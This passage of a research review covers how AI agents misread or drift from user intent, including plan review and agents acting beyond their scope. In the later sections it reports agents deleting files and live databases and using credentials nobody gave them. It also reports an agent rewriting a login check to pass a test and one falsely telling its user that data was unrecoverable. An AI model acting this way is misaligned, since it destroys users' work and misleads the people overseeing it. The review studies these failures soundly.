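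Answers also grew longer as models patched earlier ones instead of starting again. Even correct programs were 27% longer when the instruction came in pieces than when it was given all at once. Longer replies tended to score lower on five of the six tasks, perhaps because they contain more assumptions. The two reasoning models tested, which work through a problem at length before answering, declined about as much as the others.

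Models also made less use of information from the middle of the conversation. When the user supplied documents over eight messages, 20% of the citations in the last summary were to documents from the eighth message, compared with 8% each for the second and third. If the recipe site's owner mentions a preference halfway through answering a long series of questions, it may therefore have less influence than her first and last answers.

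In one further task, the user supplied a German document two sentences at a time, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated it about as well as when they got it all at once. Each pair of sentences can be translated mostly without the others, so a new pair adds to the translation without changing what came before. Splitting work into self-contained parts is therefore much safer than splitting the description of one product whose requirements affect each other.

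### How far did repetition help?

Laban and colleagues tried two ways of reminding the model. In one, the user repeated all the earlier pieces with each new one. In the other, the user restated everything in a final message and gave the model another chance to answer. The table gives average scores on four tasks.

| How the model got the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
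| List of pieces, one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Earlier pieces repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| Everything restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Restating all the requirements at the end recovered about half of what the models had lost, and repeating them throughout recovered less. Even with the final restatement, GPT-4o scored 14 points lower than when it received the same information as a list with nothing before it. The difference comes from the earlier conversation, including the model's own wrong answers. Warning the model in advance that requirements might arrive in pieces improved scores by only about 1%.

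Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then take the result to a new conversation.

### How realistic were the conversations?

Laban and colleagues call the experiment a stress test rather than a measurement of natural dialogue. The model had all the necessary information by the end of every conversation, and the simulated user never misunderstood a term or gave up, so they think losses in real conversations are probably larger. That isn't certain, because the pieces were unnaturally small, and a real person who read "three hours" might object that the model had forgotten about the melting. All the tasks were also in English and had answers that a program or model could score, so the results may not apply to creative work.

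*I Scold My AI. I Would Fail A Student For That* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a Stanford study that found friction in 49.7% of 249,834 real conversations with Anthropic's models. The friction most often arose when a user made a vague request, the model guessed what they meant, and both built on the guess. This resembles the failure in the experiment, but the study did not compare these conversations with ones where the user gave complete instructions.

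### Has the effect shrunk?

The 2025 scores come from models that their developers have since replaced. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that Laban's team had rerun the six tasks on newer models. The average drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python.

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the most informative replication, came that autumn and adapted 414 of the original instructions from four of the tasks. Eight models averaged 91.7% on complete instructions and 55.4% when the instructions came in pieces. Those averages include several small models, so for each experiment the table gives the average percentage of correct answers for one model from each of the same four developers (Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI).

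| Task | 2025, whole | 2025, in pieces | 2026, whole | 2026, in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 92.9 | 69.3 | 97.5 | 93.8 |
| Maths | 90.7 | 68.1 | 96.4 | 67.7 |
| Database queries | 94.1 | 39.1 | 95.1 | 40.9 |
| Calling tools | 96.2 | 45.0 | 93.5 | 41.8 |

The 2025 models are Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1. The 2026 models are Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. The gap has nearly closed for programming, perhaps because developers now train models heavily on conversations about code. It has not closed for the other three tasks.

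Chen and colleagues scored more strictly than the other experiment, counting only the final answer, and did not test stronger models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Five of their eight models scored between 42% and 43% on database queries despite differing greatly in ability, so something in the test may have held the scores down. They also had no control with all the pieces in one message. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), which used 750 questions that require several facts to answer, found that for some systems much of the loss came from rewording the question as conversational clues, before any conversation began.

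Results on longer agent tasks are more encouraging. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026), simulated users revealed details, changed them and switched to related tasks, doing each of these twice. GPT 5.5's score fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on maths, but only from 86% to 80% on repairing real software. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the repairs fell from 86% to 84%. Three other models scored zero on the repairs, at least partly because they used up their allowed tool calls while still exploring the code.

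### Ideas the user has rejected

People who work out what they want as they go also consider options and drop them. Chen and colleagues tested this by having the user propose a change to one requirement and then either accept or reject it. Compared with the same conversation without a proposal, accuracy was 5.6 percentage points lower when the user accepted the change and 8.1 points lower when the user rejected it, even though rejecting it left the task unchanged.

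In one problem, Jairus earned $0.80 per task and Jenny earned $0.50, and the model had to calculate how much more Jairus would earn for 20 tasks. The user suggested changing Jairus's rate to $0.90, then withdrew the suggestion. GPT-5.6 Luna used $0.90 anyway and answered $8 instead of $6. Across ten models, some answers that were right without a suggestion were wrong after one was made and withdrawn. The withdrawn suggestion appeared in 60% of those wrong answers.

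The damage accumulated over repeated turns. In four models, four rejected proposals lowered accuracy by 20.8 points on average, and four rounds of questions that changed nothing lowered it by 8.1 points. Even on programming, where results had been good, Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 99% to 68% when the user only asked two questions about a requirement.

This is a problem for any method that draws out preferences through discussion. Suppose the recipe site's owner considers letting strangers publish without review, then decides against it. The conversation still clearly describes the feature she rejected, and the model may build it.

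### Can training fix it?

Several groups have trained models to better handle tasks told in pieces. Chen and colleagues had a model learn from an unmodified copy of itself that saw only the final, complete task, while the model in training saw the whole conversation. This raised average accuracy across four small and medium-sized models from 40.3% to 51.1%. *Found in Conversation* (2026) also uses a model's own behaviour on complete instructions as the standard for its answers. It concludes that training can largely close the gap when users give details later, but doesn't claim this for users who change their minds.

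In *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to keep a short running summary instead of consulting a growing history. The trained models did better even when they were later given the full history, so learning to summarise seems to have taught them to combine information.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) proposes another approach, which leaves the assistant unchanged and has a second model rewrite the conversation as explicit instructions. It argues that the problem is a gap between what users express and what models understand, and that larger models alone won't close it. The results on maths and databases are consistent with this claim. Programming results improved without such a rewriter, but developers may have changed how they train models as well as making them larger.

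### When an agent drifts from its goal

An agent can also receive a complete goal and gradually depart from it during a long task, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in a simulated investment fund. The agent was instructed to pursue one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It then traded shares over many quarters while it faced pressure to pursue another goal, such as profit.

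If $\phi_b$ is the share of the available money that the agent puts into suitable companies without any such pull, and $\phi_e$ is the share it puts there during the test, the drift score is

$$GD = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

An agent that normally invests 80% of the money in low-emission companies but 60% under pressure gets a drift score of 0.2. Arike and colleagues also measured drift through inaction, such as keeping polluting shares that the agent should have sold.

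In the first test, the pressure came from news reports and from emails in which colleagues and investors complained about the fund's direction, but nobody told the agent to change its goal. When told only what the goal was, all four models drifted from it, by 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and by 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. Also telling them that this was their only goal and that they should ignore the other one nearly eliminated the drift.

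The firmer statement did not prevent drift in the second test. The agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, though it sometimes failed to sell ones it already held. Agents generally drifted more through inaction than through action.

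Most of the drift disappeared when Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with a meaningless message of the same length, which suggests that the drift was not mainly caused by how far back in the text the original goal was. When they instead kept the messages to the agent but replaced its past actions with gibberish, drift increased with the number of examples. This suggests that agents copy their own earlier behaviour, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant. It also resembles the conversations in which models kept building on their own wrong answers.

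Arike and colleagues advise against using their simulation to compare newer models, because it was already too easy for the best one. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that recent agents mostly resist pressure in a similar simulation. But when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often adopted its drift, which matters when several agents share a project.

Drift can also come from lost context. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes commitment drift, in which the goal is missing from the agent's later context, from binding drift, in which the goal is still there but the agent loses track of what it refers to. On the recipe site, commitment drift might occur if an agent starts a new session from a summary that omits the rule about keeping departing cooks' comments. Putting the rule back could fix it. In binding drift, the agent might remember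 that it must preserve "the old folder" but no longer know which folder that means. Repeating the instruction wouldn't help much, but giving the folder's exact name might. Both kinds of drift can happen without a competing goal or anyone trying to influence the agent.

### Writing the goal down before work begins

These results count against having the model build from the conversation itself, but not against asking about one part of a task at a time, which may be the only way to learn what someone wants. After the questions, somebody can write the agreed goal as one complete statement and give it to an agent that hasn't seen the discussion. The document produced from a requirement tree is one such statement.

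Even a single message should leave out ideas the person has dropped. When Chen and colleagues added a proposal and its rejection to the end of a complete instruction, accuracy fell by 7.5 points. It is therefore safer to write "Strangers' recipes wait for approval" than to explain that the owner considered publishing them instantly and decided against it. The message should still include any prohibition she cares about, such as not touching the family photographs.

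If the model writes the statement, it can make the same mistakes it would have made in the work, such as including a rejected idea or omitting an answer from the middle of the conversation. But the owner can find a wrong sentence on a page of requirements much more easily than its effects in a finished website.

A firm statement of the goal won't prevent every kind of drift. In the investment simulation, it protected agents against pressure but not against habits they had formed during a long temporary goal. For long projects, it may help to start each stage in a fresh session with the full goal, the current subtask, and the condition that ends it. Agent developers already rely on plans and on checks before an agent declares the work finished. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that an agent may not follow its plan, and that a final check may find a deviation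 only after much wasted effort. It proposes training a second agent to watch for drift and correct it during the work. Detecting drift is difficult because each step towards the wrong goal can look reasonable.

The person may also change the goal after work has begun. *Inherited Goal Drift* warns that an agent that holds firmly to its goal may be less willing to accept correction. If the recipe site's owner decides halfway through that removing a cook's account should also remove the cook's comments, the agent has to tell her decision apart from a stray email that argues for the same thing. She can help by changing the written statement, so the agent no longer finds the old rule there.

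## Does reviewing an AI's plan help people get what they meant?

A written goal specifies what an agent should achieve, but not how. The owner of the recipe site could approve every requirement and still be horrified that the agent intends to test account deletion on her real users. Plan review gives her a chance to object before the agent acts, because she reads its proposed steps and edits or approves them.

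The procedure usually goes like this:

1. The agent drafts a list of steps, sometimes after asking about something unclear.
2. The person edits the steps, asks for a different plan, or accepts the one proposed.
3. The agent carries out the steps and shows its progress.
4. The person can interrupt to correct the agent or to do a step themselves. If the plan stops working, the agent proposes a new one.

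Reviewing a plan can prompt people to share knowledge that they wouldn't mention if asked about their goal. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, give the example of someone who asks an agent to buy a charger for a Surface laptop. The agent might reasonably plan to look on Amazon first. But the person may know that only Microsoft's site sells the official charger, and may not think to mention this until they see Amazon in the plan.

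### Two ways to share a plan

Magentic-UI is the Microsoft agent that people failed to check properly in the aquarium task. Its lead agent writes a plan and assigns the steps to helpers. If someone asks for a spreadsheet of recent papers on computer-using agents, it assigns the search to a web-browsing helper and the file to a coding helper. The person can rewrite any step or comment on the plan, and the agent doesn't start until they accept it. While it works, they can pause it and take over its browser. The agent can also ask the person for help, but its instructions are to try the helpers first.

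*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for scientific researchers that was first presented in 2024. The plan appears inside the researcher's project document, and each step is assigned to either the researcher or the agent. The researcher can reassign steps, run them one at a time, correct the agent's output (by adding a paper it missed, for example), and then change later steps in light of the result. Cocoa's plan therefore shows which work is the person's, whereas in Magentic-UI the person mostly gets a step when the agent is stuck or needs clarification.

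Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI on 162 questions that require web searches, files or code. The agent answered 30.3% correctly alone, 51.9% with a simulated user who had a human-written solution method, and 42.6% with a simulated user played by a stronger model. The researchers regard these gains as a lower bound on the value of human help because real people can step in at any moment, but that seems too generous, since real people seldom have a worked solution. The simulated user also answered the question itself whenever the agent gave no answer, which happened in 18% of tasks in the test with the solution method, so better plans explain only part of the gain.

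Twelve people used Magentic-UI for an hour. Seven of them edited plans before the agent started, usually to add their preferences. Ten made changes while the agent was working because they had not foreseen every decision. Three found that the agent did not take their changes into account.

Two studies support Cocoa's approach of letting people alternate between planning and acting. In a laboratory study with 16 researchers, Feng and colleagues found that Cocoa was easier to steer than a strong chat-based alternative and no harder to use. Seven researchers then used it for a week in their own work and valued being able to divide the steps explicitly. But even with an agent that is easy to steer, people must steer well to get a good literature review.

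### An experiment with 248 people

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people's involvement led to better results. The study gave 248 people six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill, with an assistant that ran on GPT-3.5-turbo in a simulated environment. One group only watched, one could edit the plan, one could check each action as the assistant carried out the plan, and one could do both. People who edited plans could add, delete, rewrite or split steps. People who checked actions could approve each one, comment on it, or specify a different one.

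He and colleagues chose three tasks for which the assistant's plan was flawed and three for which it was perfect. The table shows plan quality on a scale from 1 to 5, with averages for the two groups that could edit, and the percentage of attempts in which the agent carried out the task correctly.

| Task | Original plan | Edited plan | Success, no involvement | Success, full involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
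| Exchanging currency | 2 | 2.3–2.4 | 0 | 13 |
| Paying a credit card | 3 | 2.9 | 78 | 75 |
| Booking a TV repair | 3 | 2.7–2.9 | 44 | 52 |
| Setting alarms | 5 | 4.3–4.8 | 95 | 82 |
| Booking flights | 5 | 4.6–4.8 | 98 | 90 |
| Planning a trip to Japan | 5 | 4.6–4.7 | 6 | 22 |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 54 | 56 |

The difference between 54% and 56% is not statistically significant. People who could only edit the plan did worst, at 47%, and those who could only check the actions reached 53%.

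Editing clearly improved one plan, the one for the currency task. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The assistant could perform only one action per step, but it had put both transactions in the same step, so it always left one out. Splitting the step fixes this, but most people left it as it was, even though a tutorial had explained the one-action rule. Editing made all three perfect plans worse, as well as the flawed plan for the TV repair. The damage mattered most for the alarms, where success fell significantly.

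Even a perfect plan led to a wrong result about a third of the time, usually because the agent filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action. For the trip to Japan, it tended to pick an itinerary that did not match the request. This error could not have been seen in the plan. Checking the agent's actions raised success on that task from about 5% to about 23%. He et al. conclude that involving people during execution helps more consistently than involving them in planning.

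They also recalculated the results without the cases in which editing had made a plan worse. Success with full involvement was then 58%, an estimate of what people might achieve if their edits never did harm.

The assistant ran on a 2023 model, and current agents would make far fewer of these mistakes. Participants also had the full task in writing, as in most of the tests of clarifying questions, so the experiment did not show whether reviewing a plan helps people discover a preference they had not stated.

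### Why people approve plausible but wrong plans

He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome. Averaging the published figures for the two groups that could not edit plans shows that people trusted 87% of the flawed plans and 87% of the perfect ones, so their trust was no guide to whether a plan was good. Being able to edit did not help either, as people in all four groups correctly trusted or distrusted a plan only about half the time.

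The likely reason is that the flawed plans looked good. They had a clear numbered structure and covered most of what the task required. One participant said, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". People using Magentic-UI had made the same mistake when judging finished work, accepting wrong answers because the agent's process seemed reasonable.

Some faults are also hard to see in a plan because it describes actions in general terms. "Exchange the currencies" sounds complete unless the reader thinks about how the agent will carry it out. On the recipe site, "remove the departing cook's data" could mean deleting only her profile, or also deleting her recipes and every comment other people left under them. The owner may approve the step with one meaning in mind while the agent follows the other.

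People who had more experience with automatic assistants, or who tended to trust technology, were slightly worse at judging whether the agent had carried out a task correctly.

He and colleagues suggest showing the predicted action beside each step of the plan, so that people can see what the agent would do and how an edit would change it. They also suggest running the whole plan in a simulation first, so that the person can look at the result and decide whether to revise anything. They did not test either idea, but both would give the reviewer something more definite to check than a well-written sentence.

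People who could edit plans also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and those who checked actions reported more effort. Involvement lowered their confidence as well, but it didn't make them more suspicious of flawed plans in particular, which could have made the lower confidence useful.

### Does it help to review assumptions as well as steps?

A plan can be wrong because it rests on a wrong assumption about the task. In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues (2024) therefore built tools that list the AI's assumptions and let people edit them. Eighteen people who regularly analysed data in Python did two tasks with each of three tools based on GPT-4 Turbo.

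The conversational tool solved the whole task at once and then took follow-up messages. The stepwise tool worked on one subgoal at a time, showing its assumptions first and then its code. The phasewise tool handled the whole task in three phases: assumptions about the data, a plan, and code. People could edit each phase before the next began.

The researchers designed the tasks so that the AI would fail without help. One task was to find Nivea's five highest-rated products, but the data listed several Nivea sub-brands under separate names and the ratings needed cleaning. A person had to notice both problems. In ten trial runs of each task on each tool, the AI never succeeded alone.

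Participants felt more in control with the stepwise and phasewise tools than with the conversational one, and found it easier to intervene, fix mistakes and check the work. One participant said they tended to accept the assumptions uncritically in the conversational tool, where they could not edit them. But neither the time people took nor their ratings of how easy the AI was to steer differed significantly between the tools.

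In 31 of the 108 attempts, people declared a task finished while an error remained, and the researcher gave them a hint. People needed 13 hints with the conversational tool, 10 with the phasewise tool and 8 with the stepwise tool, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only seven attempts failed, too few to compare the tools, but fewer of the other 101 would have succeeded without the hints.

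When people changed an early assumption, the tool regenerated everything after it and discarded their later corrections, so some people avoided early edits. Several disliked the stepwise tool because it did not show what was coming next. A better design might show an outline of the whole plan, let people correct one step at a time, and mark the later steps that a correction affects instead of rewriting them all.

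### Feeling in control and getting better results

Kazemitabaar and colleagues found that people felt more in control but did not get measurably better results. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues later found the reverse in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026). They had 297 people write two business briefs with the help of GPT-5.3. For the first brief, about half used an interface with a "scaffold", a set of panels that helped them think about the task before the AI wrote anything. One panel asked about the goal, including who would read the brief and what it should achieve. The next offered ways to split up the analysis and structure the text. The others had an ordinary chat window beside their document.

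Briefs written with the scaffold were rated better. The difference was 0.09 points when a language model scored all the briefs from 1 to 4, and 0.44 when people rated about a fifth of them. But people who used the scaffold found the AI less helpful, felt less in control and reported a heavier mental load. They also took about 28 minutes, compared with 16 for the others.

As with the split programs, people's preferences are a poor guide to what helps them. Kewenig and colleagues cite another experiment in which the technique that most reduced over-reliance on AI-written plans was not the one participants found most helpful.

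Unlike ordinary plan review, the scaffold required people to make choices before they saw a draft, which may be part of why it worked. Deciding first what the brief should achieve gives people a standard for judging what the AI writes. If they see a fluent plan first, they may simply adopt it. The experiment tested the two panels together, so it can't show whether clarifying the goal or splitting the task helped more.

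Nobody had the scaffold for the second brief. The researchers coded how far people split the task in their own requests, on a scale from 0 to 18. Those who had used the scaffold averaged 5.94 and the others 4.65. On a similar scale from 0 to 21 for how clearly people stated their goals, the averages were 8.49 and 6.43. Practising with the scaffold seems to have helped, at least within the same session, but both groups did little splitting. About 40% of all participants scored zero because they had pasted in at least half of the task description or of its short reminder, even though the best briefs earned a bonus. It would therefore be unwise to rely on users to split tasks without help.

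### How developers steer agents in practice

Programmers who use coding agents in their own projects give much of their direction after they see the agent's work. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions between coding agents and developers who had agreed to share them. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, and interrupted it in another 4.5%. The agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification.

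A language model sorted the sessions by how the user behaved. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal throughout and corrects the agent's output in detail. Users who changed their goal partway through were much rarer, at 8% of sessions or fewer. Much of the pushback therefore seems to come from a gap between a fairly stable intention and what the agent did, which plan review is meant to close. The figures do not measure how many corrections reviewing a plan first would have prevented. Some faults, such as a confusing page layout, are easy to see in the result but almost impossible to spot in a plan.

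Late correction is wasteful, since only 59% of the code the agents produced ended up in the developers' projects. Closer involvement seems to have helped. The median cost per 100 lines that the developer kept was $0.92 when the developer and the agent both wrote code, and $2.71 when the agent wrote nearly all of it. Code from the second group also introduced about three times as many security vulnerabilities per line. Developers may have delegated different kinds of work in the two cases, so this comparison can't prove that involvement caused the difference. The developers were also early adopters working on public projects, who probably know better than most people how to correct an agent.

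### When approvals become tiresome

Some systems ask people to approve individual actions as well as the plan. Magentic-UI's developers labelled each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The agent must ask before it uploads a file, for example, but it can scroll down a page without asking. Clicking a button may or may not be reversible, so a language model decides each time whether the person needs to approve the click.

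Six of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI thought the agent didn't need to ask before adding something to a shopping basket. Two found the number of approvals about right, and two preferred more than were strictly necessary. Several wanted to approve payments. Three complained about having to approve a new plan when they had just asked for the change themselves.

People who are annoyed by approval requests can become careless about reading them. If 199 out of 200 requests are harmless, someone who approves everything will almost always be right and have little reason to read the harmful one. But Mozannar and colleagues recorded people's opinions after an hour's use, so their study does not show how attention changes over weeks or how often a tired person approves a harmful action.

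In the study by He and colleagues, people trusted 87% of the flawed plans, which is the closest figure to an approval rate in these experiments. Each participant saw only six plans, so fatigue is unlikely to be the main explanation. Asking for approval less often might keep people more attentive, but it would not make the flaws in a plausible plan easier to spot. One Magentic-UI participant noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website and decided to trust it anyway.

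### Which steps need the person?

Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Human Tool*, propose that the AI should manage the work and call on the person only for particular steps, much as it calls on software tools. It splits the task into small pieces and checks each one against three conditions:

- **Capability:** The step needs something people do better, such as creative judgement or action in the physical world. On the recipe site, somebody might have to cook a dish to find out whether the instructions work.
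- **Information:** The step depends on expertise, private facts or preferences that the AI does not have. Only the owner knows whether she wants the site to feel like a family scrapbook or a magazine.
- **Authority:** Somebody must take responsibility or give permission. Deleting a cook's account belongs here even if the AI is certain that the owner would agree.

Tang and colleagues tested the idea with 32 people and GPT-4o. Half planned trips and half wrote story outlines, and each person used both the new system and an ordinary assistant they directed themselves. The travel plans scored 86.7% for accuracy with the new system and 72.7% with the ordinary assistant. The stories also scored higher with the new system. People reported significantly less mental effort for the stories but not for the trips. Some felt "carried along" by the system's strong guidance.

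Besides choosing when to involve people, the new system led them through the task and encouraged them, so we can't tell from the results how much the three conditions contributed. The conditions also work only if the AI recognises when one applies. If it treats other people's comments as ordinary data, it won't ask the owner before deleting them. The owner should therefore be able to see which decisions the AI made without her, in case one was hers to make.

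### When is review worth its cost?

A simple calculation brings together the benefits and harms of letting people edit plans. Let $p$ be the chance that a plan has a serious fault, $d$ the chance that the reviewer finds and fixes it, and $h$ the chance that the reviewer spoils a sound plan. If acting on a bad plan costs $L$ and the review itself costs $c$, review is worthwhile when

$$\big(p\,d - (1-p)\,h\big)\,L > c$$

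Suppose that 20% of an agent's plans have a serious fault, and that a reviewer fixes 30% of the faulty plans but spoils 5% of the sound ones. Review then lowers the share of faulty plans by $0.2 \times 0.3 - 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.02$, or two percentage points. If a bad plan wastes five hours, a review saves six minutes on average, so it should take less than six minutes.

If the agent improves until only 10% of its plans are faulty, the expression becomes $0.1 \times 0.3 - 0.9 \times 0.05 = -0.015$. Editing now does more harm than good, even if it takes no time. Higher stakes don't change this, because a larger $L$ also increases the expected harm. This fits what happened to the perfect plans in the study by He and colleagues. It also fits a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, discussed by Tang and colleagues, which found that combining people and AI tended to improve results when people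 were better at the task alone and worsen them when the AI was better.

The calculation also suggests how to make review more useful. People are less likely to spoil a plan if they can object to a step and leave the agent to revise it, or if they can see what an edit would change before they accept it. They are more likely to catch a fault if the plan states its assumptions and consequences in terms they understand. They have the greatest advantage over the agent when the fault concerns their own preferences, because the agent can't learn what only they know by planning better.

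The recipe site's owner should therefore spend her time on steps that would reveal whether the agent has misunderstood her, or that would be hard to undo. She has good reason to read a proposal to email every cook or to change what happens to their comments. She gains little from changing the order in which the agent writes its files, and might make the plan worse. For work she can easily reverse, such as a page's layout, it is often less work to let the agent finish and then correct what she sees. When a step matters enough to review in advance, she should also check what the agent did, because an agent can carry out a sound plan badly.

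## Do AI agents stay within the limits people intended?

Reviewing a plan lets a person object to the steps it lists, but an agent can also do things that no step mentions. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which someone asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth looks like an outdated settings file but holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, deleted all five files when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three of the four agents tested on this folder destroyed the passwords.

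A test that checks only whether the rubbish is gone would count this as a success. But the agent left its authorised scope. Qu and colleagues count an action $op$ as out of scope if

$$op \notin A \quad\text{and}\quad \big(W(op) \neq \emptyset \ \text{ or }\ R(op) \cap S \neq \emptyset\big)$$

$A$ is the set of actions the request explicitly or implicitly permits. $W(op)$ is what the action changes, $R(op)$ is what it reads, and $S$ is a list of sensitive places, such as files where people keep passwords. Reading ordinary files therefore doesn't count, and neither does talking about deleting something without doing it.

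Reading a sensitive file counts as going beyond the limits people intended. In one run, a user asked an agent to install a service on a test server. The agent searched the command history, found an old database password and used it. The installation worked, but nobody had given the agent that password. In another run, a user asked the agent to make a failing test pass, and it rewrote the site's login check to let everybody in.

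### Two lost databases

In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite a freeze that prohibited changes to the project, according to Fortune (2025). The entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out the agent, and the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, then announced an automatic separation between development and live databases, and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

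The second case happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, as Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. An agent from the company Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a problem with its login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The volume held the live database and its backups, and the deletion took about nine seconds. Railway, which hosted the data, later restored it.

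The Replit agent broke a stated limit. At PocketOS, nothing confined the agent to the staging environment. Railway's founder said the agent had an access token (a kind of password for programs) with full permissions, and PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, complained that there had been no confirmation step. Both agents wrote long confessions when their users confronted them. These are weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it is true, and the Replit agent had just been wrong about the backups.

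Private users can lose work in the same way. Tom's Hardware reports in *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* that the professor also lost a year of lecture notes. News stories like these show that the problem is real, but they can't show how common it is.

### What happens when nobody states the scope?

To measure how often agents overstep on harmless requests, Qu and colleagues generated 500 scenarios like the untidy folder and did about 7,500 runs with four agents and six models. In every scenario, the agent could finish the job without leaving its scope. They switched off all requests for confirmation, then used fixed rules to check the files and the record of the agent's commands for forbidden actions.

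A smaller set of 76 scenarios tested whether telling the agent its limits helps. Each scenario had two versions, identical except that one included text stating the scope of the user's consent. The table gives the percentage of runs in which Claude Code took at least one out-of-scope action.

| Model in Claude Code | Scope stated | Statement removed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0 | 17.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9 | 21.1 |
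| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9 | 15.8 |

The rise from 0% to 17.1% is 13 of 76 scenarios. Qu and colleagues picked these scenarios by hand and regard the differences as an upper bound. The results were also unstable. Without the statement, MiniMax-M2.7's rate was 21.1% in the first round and 6.6% in the second.

The effect was much smaller in the main set of 500 scenarios. About a third of them explicitly marked something as out of scope, a third only hinted at the limit in the project's notes, and a third did neither. Claude Code with GLM-4.6 overstepped in 11.8% of the first group, 12.2% of the second and 14.4% of the third. With fewer than 170 scenarios in each group, the 2.6-point difference between the first and third could easily be chance. The result would also fit a true effect of up to about ten points, but it is hard to reconcile with one of 17. Qu and colleagues attribute the weaker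 effect to the four other features they varied at the same time, such as how many distracting files the folder held.

The 11.8% is worrying in itself because the agent in those scenarios had been given an explicit limit, though the figure is probably a little too high. Two people re-examined 50 runs from the study and confirmed 19 of the 25 that the rules had flagged. All six false alarms came from one kind of scenario. But some violations were clear. In one scenario with an explicit limit, another agent deleted a folder containing a database file that the company needed for legal compliance, along with a note that said "do not delete".

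### Is an agent that asks safer?

An agent is a model plus software that supplies its tools, gives it standing instructions and handles permissions. Qu and colleagues ran the same three models in four such programs. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI proceed by default, while OpenHands, they write, asks before continuing. These are the percentages of runs in which the agent took an out-of-scope action.

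| Software | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7 | 11.8 | 12.8 |
| Codex CLI | 5.4 | 6.6 | 13.5 |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4 | 10.0 | 13.1 |
| OpenHands | 1.1 | 0.2 | 4.5 |

The rates are 5.4% to 27.7% for the three that proceed and 0.2% to 4.5% for OpenHands, which asks. OpenHands also completed slightly more of its tasks than the others, so its lower rates did not come from leaving work undone. With Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending only on the software.

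Asking for confirmation may not explain the difference. The researchers had switched off the confirmation setting in OpenHands too, so its low rates must have come at least partly from something else, such as the instructions it gives the model.

*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, casts more doubt on the explanation. It ran 10,000 harmless tasks on four agents with five models each, and 19.5% led to an out-of-scope action. Across the 20 combinations, the rate ranged from 4.8% for Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex to 57.2% for OpenHands with GLM-5. These rates are not comparable with the earlier ones or with everyday use, because the study spent more of its runs on the kinds of scenario where each combination had already failed and added small nudges towards overstepping. Even so, the agent software accounted for 56% of the variation and the model for 21%. The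 remaining 23% depended on the particular pairing, so an agent that is safe with one model may not be safe with another.

### Which missing details lead agents astray?

Some omissions from people's instructions do far more damage than others. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 69 families of tasks in running software, such as deleting an old branch (a separate version of a program's code) or restarting a test server. They based each family on a documented incident, security flaw or behaviour of a real tool. Each task came in 32 wordings, with the same files and correct action. The wordings combined four levels of clarity about the action, four levels of precision about its target, and two settings, one where a mistake would stay contained and one where it would spread through a shared or live system. A precise request named a single object, while a vague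 one might refer to "the old one" when several would fit.

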